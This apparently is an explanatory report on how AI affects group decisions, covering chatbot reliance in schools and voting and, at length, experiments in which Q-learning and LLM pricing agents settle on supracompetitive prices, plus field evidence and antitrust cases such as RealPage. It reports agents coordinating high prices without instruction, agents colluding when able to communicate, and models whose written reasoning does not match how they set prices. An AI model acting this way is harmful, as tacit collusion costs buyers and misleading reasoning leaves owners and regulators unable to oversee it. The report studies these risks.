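The clearest evidence of lost practice comes from schools. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues studied nearly 1,000 Turkish secondary-school students and gave some of them a chatbot for mathematics practice. Students whose chatbot resembled ordinary ChatGPT did 48% better during practice than those without AI, but 17% worse in a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm.

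Evidence about adults relies more on self-reports. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who used AI at work. Those with more confidence in the AI reported thinking less critically about the task. But people may trust the AI more on easy tasks that need less thought, so the survey doesn't establish that AI weakened their judgement.

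Mathematics practice is only a rough guide to politics, where many people never compared candidates carefully. A voter who asks a chatbot one question instead of reading for an hour may lose practice, but one who would otherwise have copied a friend's choice may gain practice by asking the chatbot to explain the arguments.

### Newspapers, textbooks and search engines

People relied on shared sources long before chatbots. A textbook error can mislead a whole generation of pupils, and most readers of a local newspaper never check its reporting. So real voters were never as independent as the 101 voters in the jury theorem. A more accurate shared source might improve on the old ones.

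Suppose 20 of the 101 voters already copy a newspaper that is right 70% of the time. The majority is then right about 80% of the time, and switching those 20 readers to a chatbot that is right 80% of the time raises this to 87%. Now suppose the 20 are instead split evenly between two such newspapers whose mistakes are independent. The majority is then right about 93% of the time, so moving all 20 to the chatbot lowers the group's accuracy to 87%, even though the chatbot is more accurate than either newspaper.

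Some experiments suggest that chatbots are at least as good as the sources they replace. *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports randomised trials in which talking to a chatbot increased people's political knowledge about as much as searching the internet did. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots exposed users to fewer uncorrected falsehoods than ordinary search results did, though AI search summaries exposed them to more. In the June test of voting answers, all six models usually refuted false claims in English, and none affirmed them more than 4% of the time.

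A chatbot built around a reliable source may do better still. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* reports an experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas. Some used an AI voter guide based on data from Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan election encyclopaedia, while others used whatever source they preferred. Those who used the guide chose candidates who more closely matched their policy preferences, and they reported less hostility towards the other party. This is evidence that a common source can help people vote for what they already want. But an error in Ballotpedia could reach everyone who used the guide.

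Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that newspapers, unlike chatbots, make their mistakes in public. A rival paper can correct a false story for the same audience, whereas usually only one user sees a chatbot's answer. Search results are also partly private, but they show several sources side by side, while a chatbot usually combines them into one answer. Regular published tests can expose a chatbot's common errors to competitors and journalists, as the two election tests did, but researchers have to guess what voters are asking and repeat the tests whenever a supplier changes its model.

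## How pricing agents reach high prices without an agreement

Markets depend on people deciding independently, but many sellers now leave their pricing to software. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites research finding that, in a sample of over 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon, more than a third of the vendors had automated their pricing by 2015. In simulated markets, pricing agents have repeatedly settled on high prices without being instructed to and with no way to communicate except through the prices themselves.

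### Two sellers and two benchmark prices

Most of these experiments use the same simple market. Two sellers offer similar but not identical products, such as two brands of coffee, to 100 potential customers. Each unit costs the seller $1. In every period both sellers choose a price at the same time, and each customer then buys from one of them or buys nothing.

Each product has an attraction, A, which falls as its price rises:

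A = e^((a − p) ÷ μ)

Here e is about 2.718, p is the price and a is the product's quality. The symbol μ measures how different the two products seem to customers. When it is low, most customers will switch brands for a small saving. Calvano and colleagues set a to 2 and μ to 0.25. The first seller's sales are then

sales = 100 × A₁ ÷ (A₁ + A₂ + 1)

where A₁ and A₂ are the attractions of the two products and the 1 stands for the option of buying nothing. The seller's profit is its sales multiplied by its price minus $1.

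A company that owned both brands would charge about $1.93 for each, the monopoly price. At a higher price it would lose too many customers, and at a lower price it would earn too little on each sale.

Two rivals have a reason to charge less. If one charges $1.93, the other's most profitable price is $1.66. The first seller's best reply is then $1.55, and the next replies are $1.51 and $1.49. The cuts keep shrinking and stop at about $1.47, where neither seller can earn more by changing only its own price. Economists call this the Nash price, or the competitive price. It is still well above cost because some customers prefer each brand and will pay extra for it. Any price above $1.47 in this market is supracompetitive.

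| Prices | First seller's profit | Second seller's profit | Customers who buy nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge $1.47 | 22.29 | 22.29 | 6 |
| Both charge $1.93 | 33.75 | 33.75 | 27 |
| First charges $1.66, second $1.93 | 41.17 | 20.08 | 16 |

Calvano and colleagues used a market of size 1 instead of 100 customers, so their profits are a hundredth of these (about 0.223 at the competitive price and 0.337 at the monopoly price).

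### When undercutting does not pay

Both sellers earn more at $1.93 than at $1.47, but each would earn more still by undercutting the other. If they competed only once, neither would have a reason to keep its price high, but sellers who compete repeatedly have to consider what the other will do next.

Suppose each seller charges $1.93 as long as the other does, but charges $1.47 from then on if the other ever undercuts. A seller who undercuts earns 41.17 once and 22.29 in every later period, instead of the 33.75 per period from keeping the high price.

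Whether a seller does better by keeping to the high price or undercutting depends on how much it cares about later profit. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of a dollar of profit that arrives one period later. With a discount factor of 0.95, that dollar is worth 95 cents now, and a dollar two periods away is worth about 90 cents. At this discount factor, keeping to the high price, which earns 33.75 every period, is worth 675 today, while undercutting is worth only about 465. With a discount factor of 0.3, undercutting is better, because it is worth 50.7 and keeping to the high price is worth 48.2.

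To find the point where the answer changes, let C be the collusive profit (33.75), D the profit from the best one-period deviation, which here means undercutting (41.17), and N the competitive profit (22.29). Keeping to the high price is at least as good as undercutting if

C ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ D + δN ÷ (1 − δ)

which simplifies to

δ ≥ (D − C) ÷ (D − N)

In this market the threshold is (41.17 − 33.75) ÷ (41.17 − 22.29) = 7.42 ÷ 18.88, or about 0.39. The top of the fraction is what a seller gains by undercutting, and the bottom is the gap between the profit from undercutting and the profit during the punishment. A weaker punishment would raise the threshold. A third seller would also raise it, to about 0.49, because there would be more customers to take from rivals.

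Real businesses are usually far more patient than this, especially if a period is a day or an hour, so high prices can last. They aren't guaranteed, though, because always charging $1.47 is also a sensible response to a rival who does the same. To get from there to $1.93 without talking, both sellers would have to raise their prices at about the same time and each expect the other to punish a cut. Economists have long regarded this as hard for people, particularly with more than two or three sellers.

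### Learning prices by trial and error

Calvano and colleagues tested whether pricing software could reach high prices without an agreement. They used Q-learning, a simple method in which a program tries actions and keeps a running estimate of how well each one works.

Each agent in the study could choose among 15 prices, from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the monopoly price. Its memory held only the two prices from the previous period, which gave 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations. Its whole strategy was a table of 225 × 15 = 3,375 numbers, one for each price it could choose in each situation. Each number was an estimate of the total profit that would follow from that choice, with later profit discounted.

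After each period the agent updated one of them:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just earned + δ × best estimate for the new situation)

The learning rate, α, is the weight given to the latest experience. In the main experiment it was 0.15, and the discount factor was 0.95. Suppose the old estimate for charging $1.70 was 600. The agent charges $1.70, earns 30 and reaches a situation where its highest estimate for any price is 620. The latest experience gives a value of 30 + 0.95 × 620 = 619, so the estimate rises to 0.85 × 600 + 0.15 × 619, or about 603.

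An agent that always chose the price with the highest estimate would never discover that another price was better. The agents therefore began by choosing at random and did so less and less often. With the main settings, they still chose at random about 14% of the time after 500,000 periods. They had no information about costs or demand, and nothing in the program referred to cooperation or punishment.

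### What the Q-learning agents did

Calvano and colleagues measured profit gain, which is 0% if the sellers earn the competitive profit and 100% if they earn the monopoly profit. The average gain was between 70% and 90% across a wide range of learning settings. It was 85% over the 1,000 runs of the main experiment, equivalent to a profit of about 32 per seller in the market of 100 customers.

Two findings suggest that the high prices were not simply a result of poor learning. First, in about half of the runs, each agent learned the most profitable response to the other's strategy, at least in the situations that arose, and on average the agents missed only 0.2% of the available profit. Second, agents that had no reason to cooperate priced much more competitively. When the researchers lowered the discount factor to 0.35, just under the theoretical threshold, the profit gain fell to 16%. Up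 to 12 percentage points of that gain could come from the limited choice of prices, since none of the 15 options exactly matched the competitive price. Agents with no memory of past prices, which could not punish each other, also made only modest gains.

Calvano and colleagues then forced one agent to cut its price for one period. The other agent responded by cutting its own price, and in most cases both returned to their old prices within five to seven periods. The agent that was forced to cut its price lost money by doing so in more than 95% of cases. The researchers concluded that the agents had learned tacit collusion, meaning high prices sustained by the expectation of punishment. That explanation is now in dispute, although both sides agree that the prices are high, because *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) and *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*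 (2026) found that such agents also cut their prices after a rival raises its price.

The profit gain fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. It also fell below 60% when one seller entered and left the market at random.

The number of available prices may matter more. Calvano and colleagues still found a profit gain of 70% when agents could choose among 100 prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso measured prices instead of profits, on a scale from 0 at the competitive price to 1 at the monopoly price, and found that the score fell from 0.64 with 15 available prices to 0.24 with 100. Training time may explain part of the difference, because Lopes de Moraes and De Losso stopped training after 2 million periods, whereas Calvano and colleagues waited until behaviour had settled. Real shops can set prices to the cent, so the version with 15 prices probably makes coordination look easier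 than it is.

The agents also learned slowly. With typical settings they needed about 850,000 periods to settle, which would take eight years if they changed prices every five minutes. A company could train its agent in a simulation first, but much of what the agents learned worked only with the partner they had trained with. When the researchers paired agents that had trained with different partners, the profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%. It then recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time, but that still meant tens of thousands of periods of real sales. For several years these delays were a good reason to doubt that self-taught collusion would appear in ordinary shops.

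### Pricing agents built on language models

An LLM needs no training in a particular market, because a seller can explain the task in a paragraph. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put LLM agents into the market that Calvano and colleagues had used. They released the study in January 2024 and last extended it in August 2026.

The researchers first tested several models, each as the only seller in a market, because testing a model against a competitor would reveal little if it couldn't set prices alone. Only OpenAI's GPT-4 found the monopoly price, which it did in all three of its runs, so the main experiment used GPT-4 for both sellers.

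In every period, each agent received a prompt with its cost per unit, a price above which no customer would buy, and a record of the previous 100 periods. The record contained both sellers' prices but only the agent's own sales and profit. The researchers did not give the agents the demand formula or tell them that the competitor was a computer program. Because an LLM keeps no memory between requests, each agent also wrote down its plans and insights and received these notes in the next period. In a separate test with a single seller, GPT-4 found the monopoly price in all 12 runs with its notes, but in only 6 of 12 when the researchers erased them.

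The agents could not send each other messages, so price was their only signal. Their instructions were to make the highest possible profit in the long run, with no suggestion that they should cooperate, retaliate or avoid a price war. Fish and colleagues also mention an experiment by the company Andon Labs, in which LLM agents had other ways to communicate and used them to collude.

Fish and colleagues ran this market 42 times for 300 periods each, with two versions of the prompt, and averaged prices over the last 50 periods. Both versions led to prices and profits above competitive levels. The agents needed at most a few hundred periods to reach them, compared with hundreds of thousands for Q-learning. If a shop changed its prices once a day, 300 periods would be about ten months.

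### How one sentence in the prompt changed prices

The two prompts shared an opening paragraph and an instruction to explore many pricing strategies. The profit-focused prompt then added a reminder of the agent's main goal and the rule that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". The undercutting prompt instead allowed risky or aggressive experiments and included the statement that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

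A shopkeeper could reasonably have written either prompt, but the profit-focused one led to clearly higher prices, sometimes even above the monopoly price, and to total profits close to a monopolist's. The undercutting prompt led to an average price of $1.69, roughly halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices.

The undercutting prompt also includes a fact about customers that the other prompt omits, which could explain the difference. To check, Fish and colleagues asked new agents given each prompt whether pricing below a competitor typically leads to more sales. All 20 answers under each prompt were yes. Agents given either prompt already had this information, so the wording seems to have changed how they used it.

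A similar contrast appeared in auctions where two agents bid for the same item and the winner paid its own bid. In their prompts, the researchers told some agents that lower bids mean lower payments and others that higher bids win more often, both of which are true. The first group made an average profit of 11.5% of the item's value, while the second bid almost the full value and made 0.6%.

Other changes mattered less. Prices stayed above competitive levels when demand varied at random, when one product was better than the other, and when one seller used the profit-focused prompt and its rival the undercutting prompt. When the prompts differed in this way, the agent with the undercutting prompt charged less and earned more. A seller may therefore lose out by choosing the profit-focused prompt if its competitor does not choose something similar.

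The researchers also tried making the agents less patient by adding to the undercutting prompt that earlier profit is always preferable. The average price fell only from $1.689 to $1.685. This is a weak test of the theory, since a seller can prefer earlier profit and still have a discount factor far above 0.39. Unexpectedly, agents' plans mentioned price wars 1.7 times as often as under the original undercutting prompt, perhaps because any mention of the future made the model produce more text about the future.

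In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model, using the profit-focused prompt in 21 runs.

| | Average price | Average profit per seller |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | $1.47 | 22.29 |
| GPT-4, undercutting prompt | $1.69 | 28.62 |
| GPT-5.2, profit-focused prompt | $1.79 | 27.19 |
| Monopoly benchmark | $1.92 | 33.75 |

GPT-5.2 charged more than GPT-4 did with the undercutting prompt but earned slightly less. If both sellers had charged $1.79 throughout, each would have made about 32.5. Their actual profits were lower, which suggests that the two prices often differed or that prices in some runs went too high, so the agents were not coordinating perfectly. The more capable agents still did not compete prices down to $1.47.

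The size of the effect depends on the model. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the main experiment with the cheaper DeepSeek-V3.1. The profit-focused prompt again produced higher prices than the undercutting prompt, and 76% of its runs ended above the competitive price. Only 29% of runs with the undercutting prompt did, and their average price was below the competitive price. Not all LLMs, therefore, price above the competitive level under both prompts.

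Changing the prompt can also lower prices. Garra added a warning against anticompetitive pricing, which reduced high prices without eliminating them. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), a plain instruction to avoid collusion worked far better, bringing prices down to about $1.03 to $1.05, close to cost and below the competitive level. But a seller that earned almost nothing on each sale would soon delete the instruction. Collusion also weakened in that study when the two agents differed, for example when a larger model competed against a smaller one. Experiments with identical agents may therefore overstate the problem in markets where sellers use different software.

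### Replacing an agent's written reasoning

The agents' notes may help explain why prices stay high. Some contained plans to avoid a price war, in which sellers keep undercutting each other, and such plans were more common with the profit-focused prompt. But an LLM can write a plan that has no influence on what it does next.

Fish and colleagues tested the connection with a method they call implantation. They restored everything in a finished run to an early period, between the 2nd and the 13th, including the record of prices and sales. They then replaced one agent's notes with a single sentence from another run, such as advice to avoid drastic price drops that could start a price war. The agent chose its price again, and the researchers compared the new price with the original. They did this with three such sentences, for both agents, in 12 periods of all 42 runs, which gave 3,024 comparisons.

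Prices rose by 3.9 cents on average, or about 9% of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. They rose by 5.8 cents for agents with the undercutting prompt and 2.0 cents for agents with the profit-focused one. Fish and colleagues suggest that the profit-focused prompt already inclined agents to avoid price wars, so the new sentence had less effect.

Erasing the old notes is unlikely to have raised prices by itself. In a second test, the researchers erased the notes in the same way but inserted sentences in favour of undercutting, and prices fell by 3.8 cents, so the content of the sentences must have mattered. No one could run this experiment on a human manager, because no one can replace a person's earlier thoughts while keeping everything else the same.

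The test shows that concern about price wars can raise an agent's next price, but it is weaker evidence that this concern explains most of the high prices. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war, and the researchers measured one price after each change, not the prices the market would have settled at. The agents also reacted only slightly to each other's prices. When a competitor's price was 10 cents lower, an agent with the profit-focused prompt charged about 1 cent less in the next period, and one with the undercutting prompt charged about 0.2 cents less.

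A seller also can't reliably tell whether its agent is colluding by reading the agent's notes. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) compared nine LLMs and found that how honestly a model described its reasoning had little to do with how high it priced. The most collusive model accurately reported that it intended to cooperate, but the steps it gave did not match how it reached its prices. The model whose steps matched best also charged prices above the competitive level.

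### Letting software write the prompt

Companies increasingly use one LLM to improve the instructions for another. The software runs the agent, examines the results, rewrites the prompt and repeats. If the aim is profit, this process could produce wording that encourages high prices, even if nobody is looking for it.

*Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (Tian, 2026) tested this with GPT-5.2. Two agents competed in four simulated markets for 30 periods each, and an LLM then revised their shared prompt. It did this three times, under instructions to give only general advice and not to turn the prompt into a secret channel between the agents.

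The sellers' total profit did not change significantly, probably because their prices were already high at the start. But their prices became steadier, and each seller's profit moved closer to what it would have earned under a monopoly (p = 0.03). The improvement carried over to markets that were not used during optimisation. By the end, the prompt instructed agents to keep a stable discount relative to the competitor, avoid matching its price exactly, and abandon experiments that went badly. An earlier version included advice to raise prices gradually whenever competitors did.

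If two sellers both follow this advice, neither has much reason to start cutting prices, and each will raise its prices when the other does. Yet collusion is never mentioned, and a manager who read the advice would probably consider it sensible business practice.

The result is preliminary because it comes from a small number of markets, and the optimiser learned from both sellers' records and gave them identical instructions. Real competitors would not normally share records or instructions unless they bought their pricing software from the same supplier. Fish and colleagues similarly suggest that competing shops could pick the same ready-made pricing assistant from an online store. Optimisation would be harder if each seller had its own optimiser and the two worked against each other.

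### A strategy that nobody chose

If both sellers in the simulated market charge $1.69 instead of $1.47, buyers pay about 15% more, and the share of customers who buy nothing rises from about 6% to about 13%.

People often judge whether a price is fair by checking what another shop charges. Similar prices at two shops are good evidence that the price is fair if the shops are competing, but much weaker evidence if their pricing programs have stopped undercutting each other. Comparing prices could therefore mislead even careful shoppers, without anyone manipulating them.

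Sellers may also lose some of their own autonomy, because they chose the goal of long-run profit but not the strategy for reaching it. Timo Klein, an economist whom Fish and colleagues quote, warned in 2020 that such businesses "may not even be aware of what strategy the algorithm has learned". The risk is greatest for sellers with the least expertise, and *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) notes that software firms increasingly offer self-learning pricing tools to less sophisticated sellers on sites such as Amazon.

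Asking the software about collusion may not help a merchant avoid it. Fish and colleagues describe a merchant who wants to compete fairly and asks ChatGPT whether it would lead them into collusion. When the researchers asked it this in October 2024, ChatGPT replied that it would not, and that coordinating prices with competitors is illegal in many places. That answer is reassuring about secret deals, but the agents in the experiments reached high prices without making one. Several merchants could get the same answer, believe it, and still all end up charging high prices.

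People also learn to avoid price wars. In a study by Han, Huffman and Liu that Fish and colleagues discuss, managers with stronger cognitive skills preferred to keep prices high, while those with weaker skills undercut rivals more often and earned less. Buyers didn't choose these managers' strategies either. But a manager who decides not to undercut a rival knows it and can be asked why, while the owner of a pricing agent may see only that profits have risen.

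An owner could learn more by running the agent against a copy of itself in a simulated market, as the researchers did. This need not be expensive, since Garra's whole set of experiments cost about $100. But the owner has little reason to do it, because the test would most likely show that the software makes money in a way the owner would rather not have to explain, and competition law mostly targets agreements between sellers, not high prices that arise without one.

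## Whether high prices mean collusion, and what the law can do

If two sellers in the simulated market both charge $2.00, well above the competitive price of $1.47, each earns about 50% more than it would under competition. They may be colluding, with each ready to punish the other for cutting its price. But each might simply charge twice what the product costs, even if the other undercut it. In that case, either seller could earn more by cutting its price, but neither has tried it.

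Agents can also overcharge by mistake. In one test in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, two agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5-mini settled at an average price of $2.31, well above the monopoly price. If both always charged that price, each would earn only about 7% more than under competition, and far less than at the monopoly price.

Buyers overpay in all these cases, but the remedies differ. A seller has its own reasons to correct a mistake that drives customers away, whereas colluding sellers would lose money if they started to compete.

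### Forcing an agent to cut its price

In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Hieu Tran and Hong Yu test directly whether agents punish undercutting. They copy a running market, including every agent's history and notes and the random numbers that will affect its later choices. They force one agent in the copy to cut its price for one period, then compare its rival's behaviour in the two versions. Suppose both agents charge $1.81 and one is forced down to $1.63. If the rival charges $1.63 in the copy but still $1.81 in the original, it has matched the whole cut, which counts as a response of 1.

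A smaller response may not be punishment. A seller that cares only about its current profit also lowers its price when a rival does, because it would otherwise lose too many customers. In this market, it would lower its price by roughly 30 to 40% of the rival's cut. Tran and Yu therefore look for a larger response and check whether the cut is still profitable.

Another test multiplies all costs and prices by ten, which should make a competent seller multiply its own price by ten. One small LLM had learned to charge its cost plus $0.50. At a cost of $1, it charged $1.50, which looked like healthy competition. At a cost of $10, it charged only $10.50, although the competitive price was about $14.73.

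| Agent | Usual price | Response to a cut | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | About $1.80 | 1.3 | Punishes |
| Small LLM trained against its own copies | $1.50 | 0 | Follows a fixed rule |
| Small LLM trained against a rival that copied its last price | $2.00 | 0 | Does not punish, in all 3 runs |
| Small LLM trained against a rival that kept undercutting | $2.00 | 1.0 | Enforces high prices in 4 of 9 runs |
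| GPT-5.2 with only a prompt | Varied widely | 1.0 | Punishes, but rarely reaches collusive prices |

The two kinds of agent that charged $2.00 earned almost the same profits when paired with their own copies, so nobody could have distinguished them by their prices and profits. One kind had learned not to undercut but did nothing when a rival undercut it. The other had learned to match every cut, which could make undercutting unprofitable.

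Even the second kind enforced high prices only weakly. Cutting prices by up to 5% was still profitable, while cutting them by 20% lost money. In two of the nine runs, the agent's copies undercut each other into a price war. Answering cheating with a price war would have earned the LLMs more, but none learned to do this by itself because they hardly ever tried it.

Of nine LLMs that set prices from a prompt alone, only GPT-5.2 punished undercutting. It reached collusive prices in two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not significantly above the competitive level. Several other models wrote about price wars in their notes but never started one.

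The audit supports the finding by Calvano and colleagues that Q-learning agents punish price cuts, though that interpretation is still disputed. It weakens one piece of evidence from Fish and colleagues, who found that an LLM agent's price tended to follow its rival's previous price. Tran and Yu found the same pattern in a model instructed to consider only current profit, which had no incentive to punish its rival. The original experiments did produce high prices, but the threat of punishment may explain less of that result.

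The audit did not include GPT-4, which Fish and colleagues used for most of their experiments, and the agents trained for the audit were very small. The audit also tested only price cuts that lasted a single period, so it could have missed an agent that punishes only repeated undercutting.

### When sellers use different agents

Real competitors may not use identical agents. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* tested several differences between agents, using an open model from DeepSeek and running each pairing ten times.

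| Two sellers | Average price | Above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient, same model and data | $1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one concerned only with current profit | $1.62 | 10% |
| Only one can see the other's past prices | $1.58 | 7% |
| LLM against a Q-learning agent that is still learning | $1.58 | 8% |
| Larger model against a smaller one | $1.78 | 21% |

The effect of hiding prices follows from the earlier calculation of how patient a colluding seller must be. If a rival notices a cut only with probability ρ, the required discount factor becomes

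δ ≥ (D − C) ÷ (D − C + ρ(C − N))

where C, D and N are again the profits from colluding, undercutting and competing. With the figures used earlier, the threshold is 0.39 if the rival always notices, 0.56 if it notices half the time and 0.87 if it notices one cut in ten.

When the agents' models differed in size, high prices took longer to emerge, about 458 rounds instead of 195, but were barely lower. The larger model tended to set a price level that the smaller one followed. Other differences between the agents also mattered less with GPT-5-mini. Its prices were 57% above the competitive level when both agents were patient, and still 36% above it when one was impatient and 42% when one could not see its rival's prices.

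Adding sellers eventually lowered prices, but by less than the study's percentages suggest. The study reports prices 36% above the competitive level with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five, but it measures all of them against the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price falls as sellers are added, to about $1.37 with three, $1.33 with four and $1.31 with five. Measured against those prices, the markups are about 46%, 23% and 15%. The three agents charged $2.00, which equals the monopoly price for three sellers.

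In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) mixed cheap models from four companies in markets with four sellers. When all the sellers used the same model, Claude sellers captured 79% of the extra profit available from collusion, Gemini sellers 72% and DeepSeek sellers 24%. GPT sellers captured none, because their prices drifted to an average of $2.62, far above the market's monopoly price of $2.05.

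Mixing models did not reliably help buyers. Sellers captured 31% of the extra profit across all the mixed markets and 40% in the single-model markets, a difference that could be due to chance. In the market with two Gemini sellers and two Claude sellers, they captured 92%. In the market with one seller on each of the four models, they captured only 2%, but that result is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of mixtures tested.

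Agents in Lee's markets also sustained high profits with little punishment. After the first 30 periods, Gemini and Claude agents answered a new undercut with their own price cut only about one time in five. Every Gemini agent opened at $3.00, and in four of the 20 all-Gemini markets the price stayed there. The agents described this as stable cooperation, although each earned less than half the competitive profit.

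### When sellers share one model

Two sellers that use the same language model may get the same advice, and the developer may later train the model on both sellers' results. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) analyses this mathematically, assuming that each seller can charge only a high or a low price. The table gives one seller's profit in an example that fits the paper's assumptions.

| | Other seller charges high | Other seller charges low |
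|---|---|---|
| Charge high | 3 | 1.5 |
| Charge low | 3.5 | 2 |

Charging the low price earns a seller more whatever the other seller does, so independent sellers should both choose it and earn 2 each. But if a shared model always gives both the same advice, one seller never charges high while the other charges low. In the records, high prices only ever earned 3 and low prices only ever earned 2, so a developer who retrains the model on those records will teach it to recommend high prices.

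The result depends on how often the two recommendations match. Suppose the model recommends each price half the time. If its two recommendations match 80% of the time, high prices earn 2.7 on average and low prices earn 2.3. If they match only half the time, high prices earn 2.25 and low prices earn 2.75, so retraining favours low prices. Retraining favours high prices when the recommendations match more than two-thirds of the time.

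Cao and Hu prove that such a threshold exists. Below it, the model ends up recommending low prices whatever its initial tendency. Above it, the outcome depends on that tendency, and if the model's output reflects it perfectly, the model almost always ends up recommending high prices. A business that removes randomness from a model's answers to make them consistent could therefore push the market above the threshold. Less frequent retraining also makes collusion more likely once the model leans towards high prices, because larger batches of data average out the chance results that might have reversed the trend.

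The theory assumes that sellers follow the advice and that the developer trains on their profits. Cao and Hu point out that several chatbot companies collect users' conversations by default, but this doesn't show that any of them trains on the results of pricing decisions. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (Jo, Wilson and colleagues, 2025), a separate theoretical study, also finds that consumers do worse when competitors' pricing algorithms are more closely correlated.

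### Petrol stations, rents and electricity

The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations. Stephanie Assad and colleagues (2024) studied places with two competing stations. Margins rose by 28% when both stations adopted pricing software, according to Cao and Hu, but did not rise when only one did, according to Lee. A margin is what the station keeps after its costs, so pump prices rose by a much smaller percentage. If a station used to keep 8 cents a litre, a 28% increase would add about 2 cents a litre to the price drivers pay.

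The pattern suggests weaker competition, because software that only helped a station predict demand should have raised its margin whatever the station next door did. But the researchers had to infer which stations had adopted the software from sudden changes in how they set prices. Stations also chose whether to adopt it, and although the researchers tried to correct for this, pairs that both adopted may have differed from other pairs in other ways. Nor can anyone copy a real town and force one station to cut its price to see how the software next door responds, so the margins don't show whether the software punished rivals for undercutting or merely stopped undercutting them.

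Broader evidence is even harder to interpret. In *The Rise of AI Pricing*, Jonathan Adams and colleagues used job advertisements to identify American firms adopting AI pricing, and found that these firms' markups grew faster than other firms' did. Larger and more productive firms were more likely to adopt it. Such a firm could raise its markup by cutting costs or learning what each customer will pay, without competing any differently.

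*Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (2026) examines large batteries that sell stored electricity, many of which leave their bidding to outside software companies. The researchers tested whether each battery's bids looked as if they took into account the profits of other batteries with the same supplier. This assumption explained the bids of batteries that shared a supplier better than it explained those of any of 500 invented groups of similar batteries with different suppliers. Bids were most alike among batteries in the same region, where they faced the same shortages, so the software may simply turn the same information into similar bids. The study also cites Calder-Wang and Kim, who found that a pricing algorithm shared by landlords took competitors' profits into account when setting rents.

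### What counts as an agreement

The Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, all of which require an agreement. If two petrol stations watch each other's signs and keep their prices high without agreeing to, they usually break no law. A court can order companies to stop making agreements, but it could hardly order them to ignore a competitor's prices. Iacobucci (2024) explains that competition law therefore mostly leaves this tacit collusion alone and relies on blocking mergers that would leave a market with too few sellers.

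Two pricing agents that learn separately to keep prices high would probably fall into this gap. A shared pricing service may not, because each seller has a contract with the service's provider. The antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp compares this to a "hub and spoke" cartel, in which competitors never talk to one another but each makes the same deal with a central organiser. If the service only collects and shares market data, courts treat the arrangement as an exchange of information, which is often legal. If each seller also commits to charging the recommended price, the arrangement becomes price-fixing.

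American courts have disagreed about where to draw this line. In 2023 a federal court considered claims that landlords had given confidential data to the software company RealPage and agreed to set rents using the pooled data. The court accepted that this could be a conspiracy. In 2025 a federal appeals court rejected a similar claim, *Gibson v. Cendyn*, against hotels that all used the same pricing software. The hotels could refuse the software's recommendations, though they usually accepted them. Hovenkamp thinks the appeals court was wrong.

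California has since amended its own competition law to cover anyone who distributes a shared pricing algorithm and "coerces another person to set or adopt a recommended price". Hovenkamp believes the hotel case would be decided differently under this law, though that is not obvious, since the hotels were free to refuse the recommended prices. The law is already being tested against software that uses competitors' data to recommend petrol prices and can send them directly to the pumps.

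European Union law covers "concerted practices" as well as agreements, so it can reach looser forms of coordination. In the *Eturas* case of 2016, the administrator of a booking system had told travel agencies that it was capping their discounts. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that courts could presume agencies that knew of the message had taken part in a concerted practice, unless they had distanced themselves from it. This reasoning could apply to a shared pricing service, but it fits poorly where independent agents only observe each other's prices. The European Commission is still gathering evidence. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026) cites the Commission's 2025 call for tenders for work on modern pricing and the risks of collusion.

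### Where the RealPage cases stand

In January 2025 the US government filed a complaint accusing RealPage and six landlords of unlawfully sharing sensitive information and using the company's software to align rents, according to the Department of Justice's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al*. RealPage agreed to settle that November. REBusinessOnline's *Justice Department, RealPage Settle Lawsuit Over Use of Revenue Management Software* lists the main terms:

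- RealPage may train its models on landlords' private data only if the data is at least 12 months old.
- Its models may not calculate geographic effects for any area smaller than a state.
- It must remove or redesign features that limited price cuts or aligned competitors' prices.
- A court-appointed monitor will check that it complies.

RealPage's lawyer told Fortune (2025) that the company's past use of private data had led to lower rents and fewer vacancies. In July 2026 the government reached another settlement, with the property manager Willow Bridge, that also restricts direct exchanges of pricing information between landlords.

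Renters had also sued RealPage and about 50 large landlords. Citing a filing of 15 October, Strupp (2026) reports in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* that a federal court in Tennessee has approved settlements in that litigation. The companies that settled deny wrongdoing, and the court did not decide who was right, according to the settlement's official website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*.

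Other cases continue. A group of states has argued that the federal settlement does not end their own claims against RealPage (Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*). In the District of Columbia's lawsuit, the judge has cancelled the March 2027 jury trial date (Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*). The settlements change how rent software works, but they do not establish when using it amounts to price-fixing.

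### Warnings, penalties and new competitors

Garra tested three ways of lowering prices in simulated markets where two agents had the profit-focused prompt. Each was tried in seven runs.

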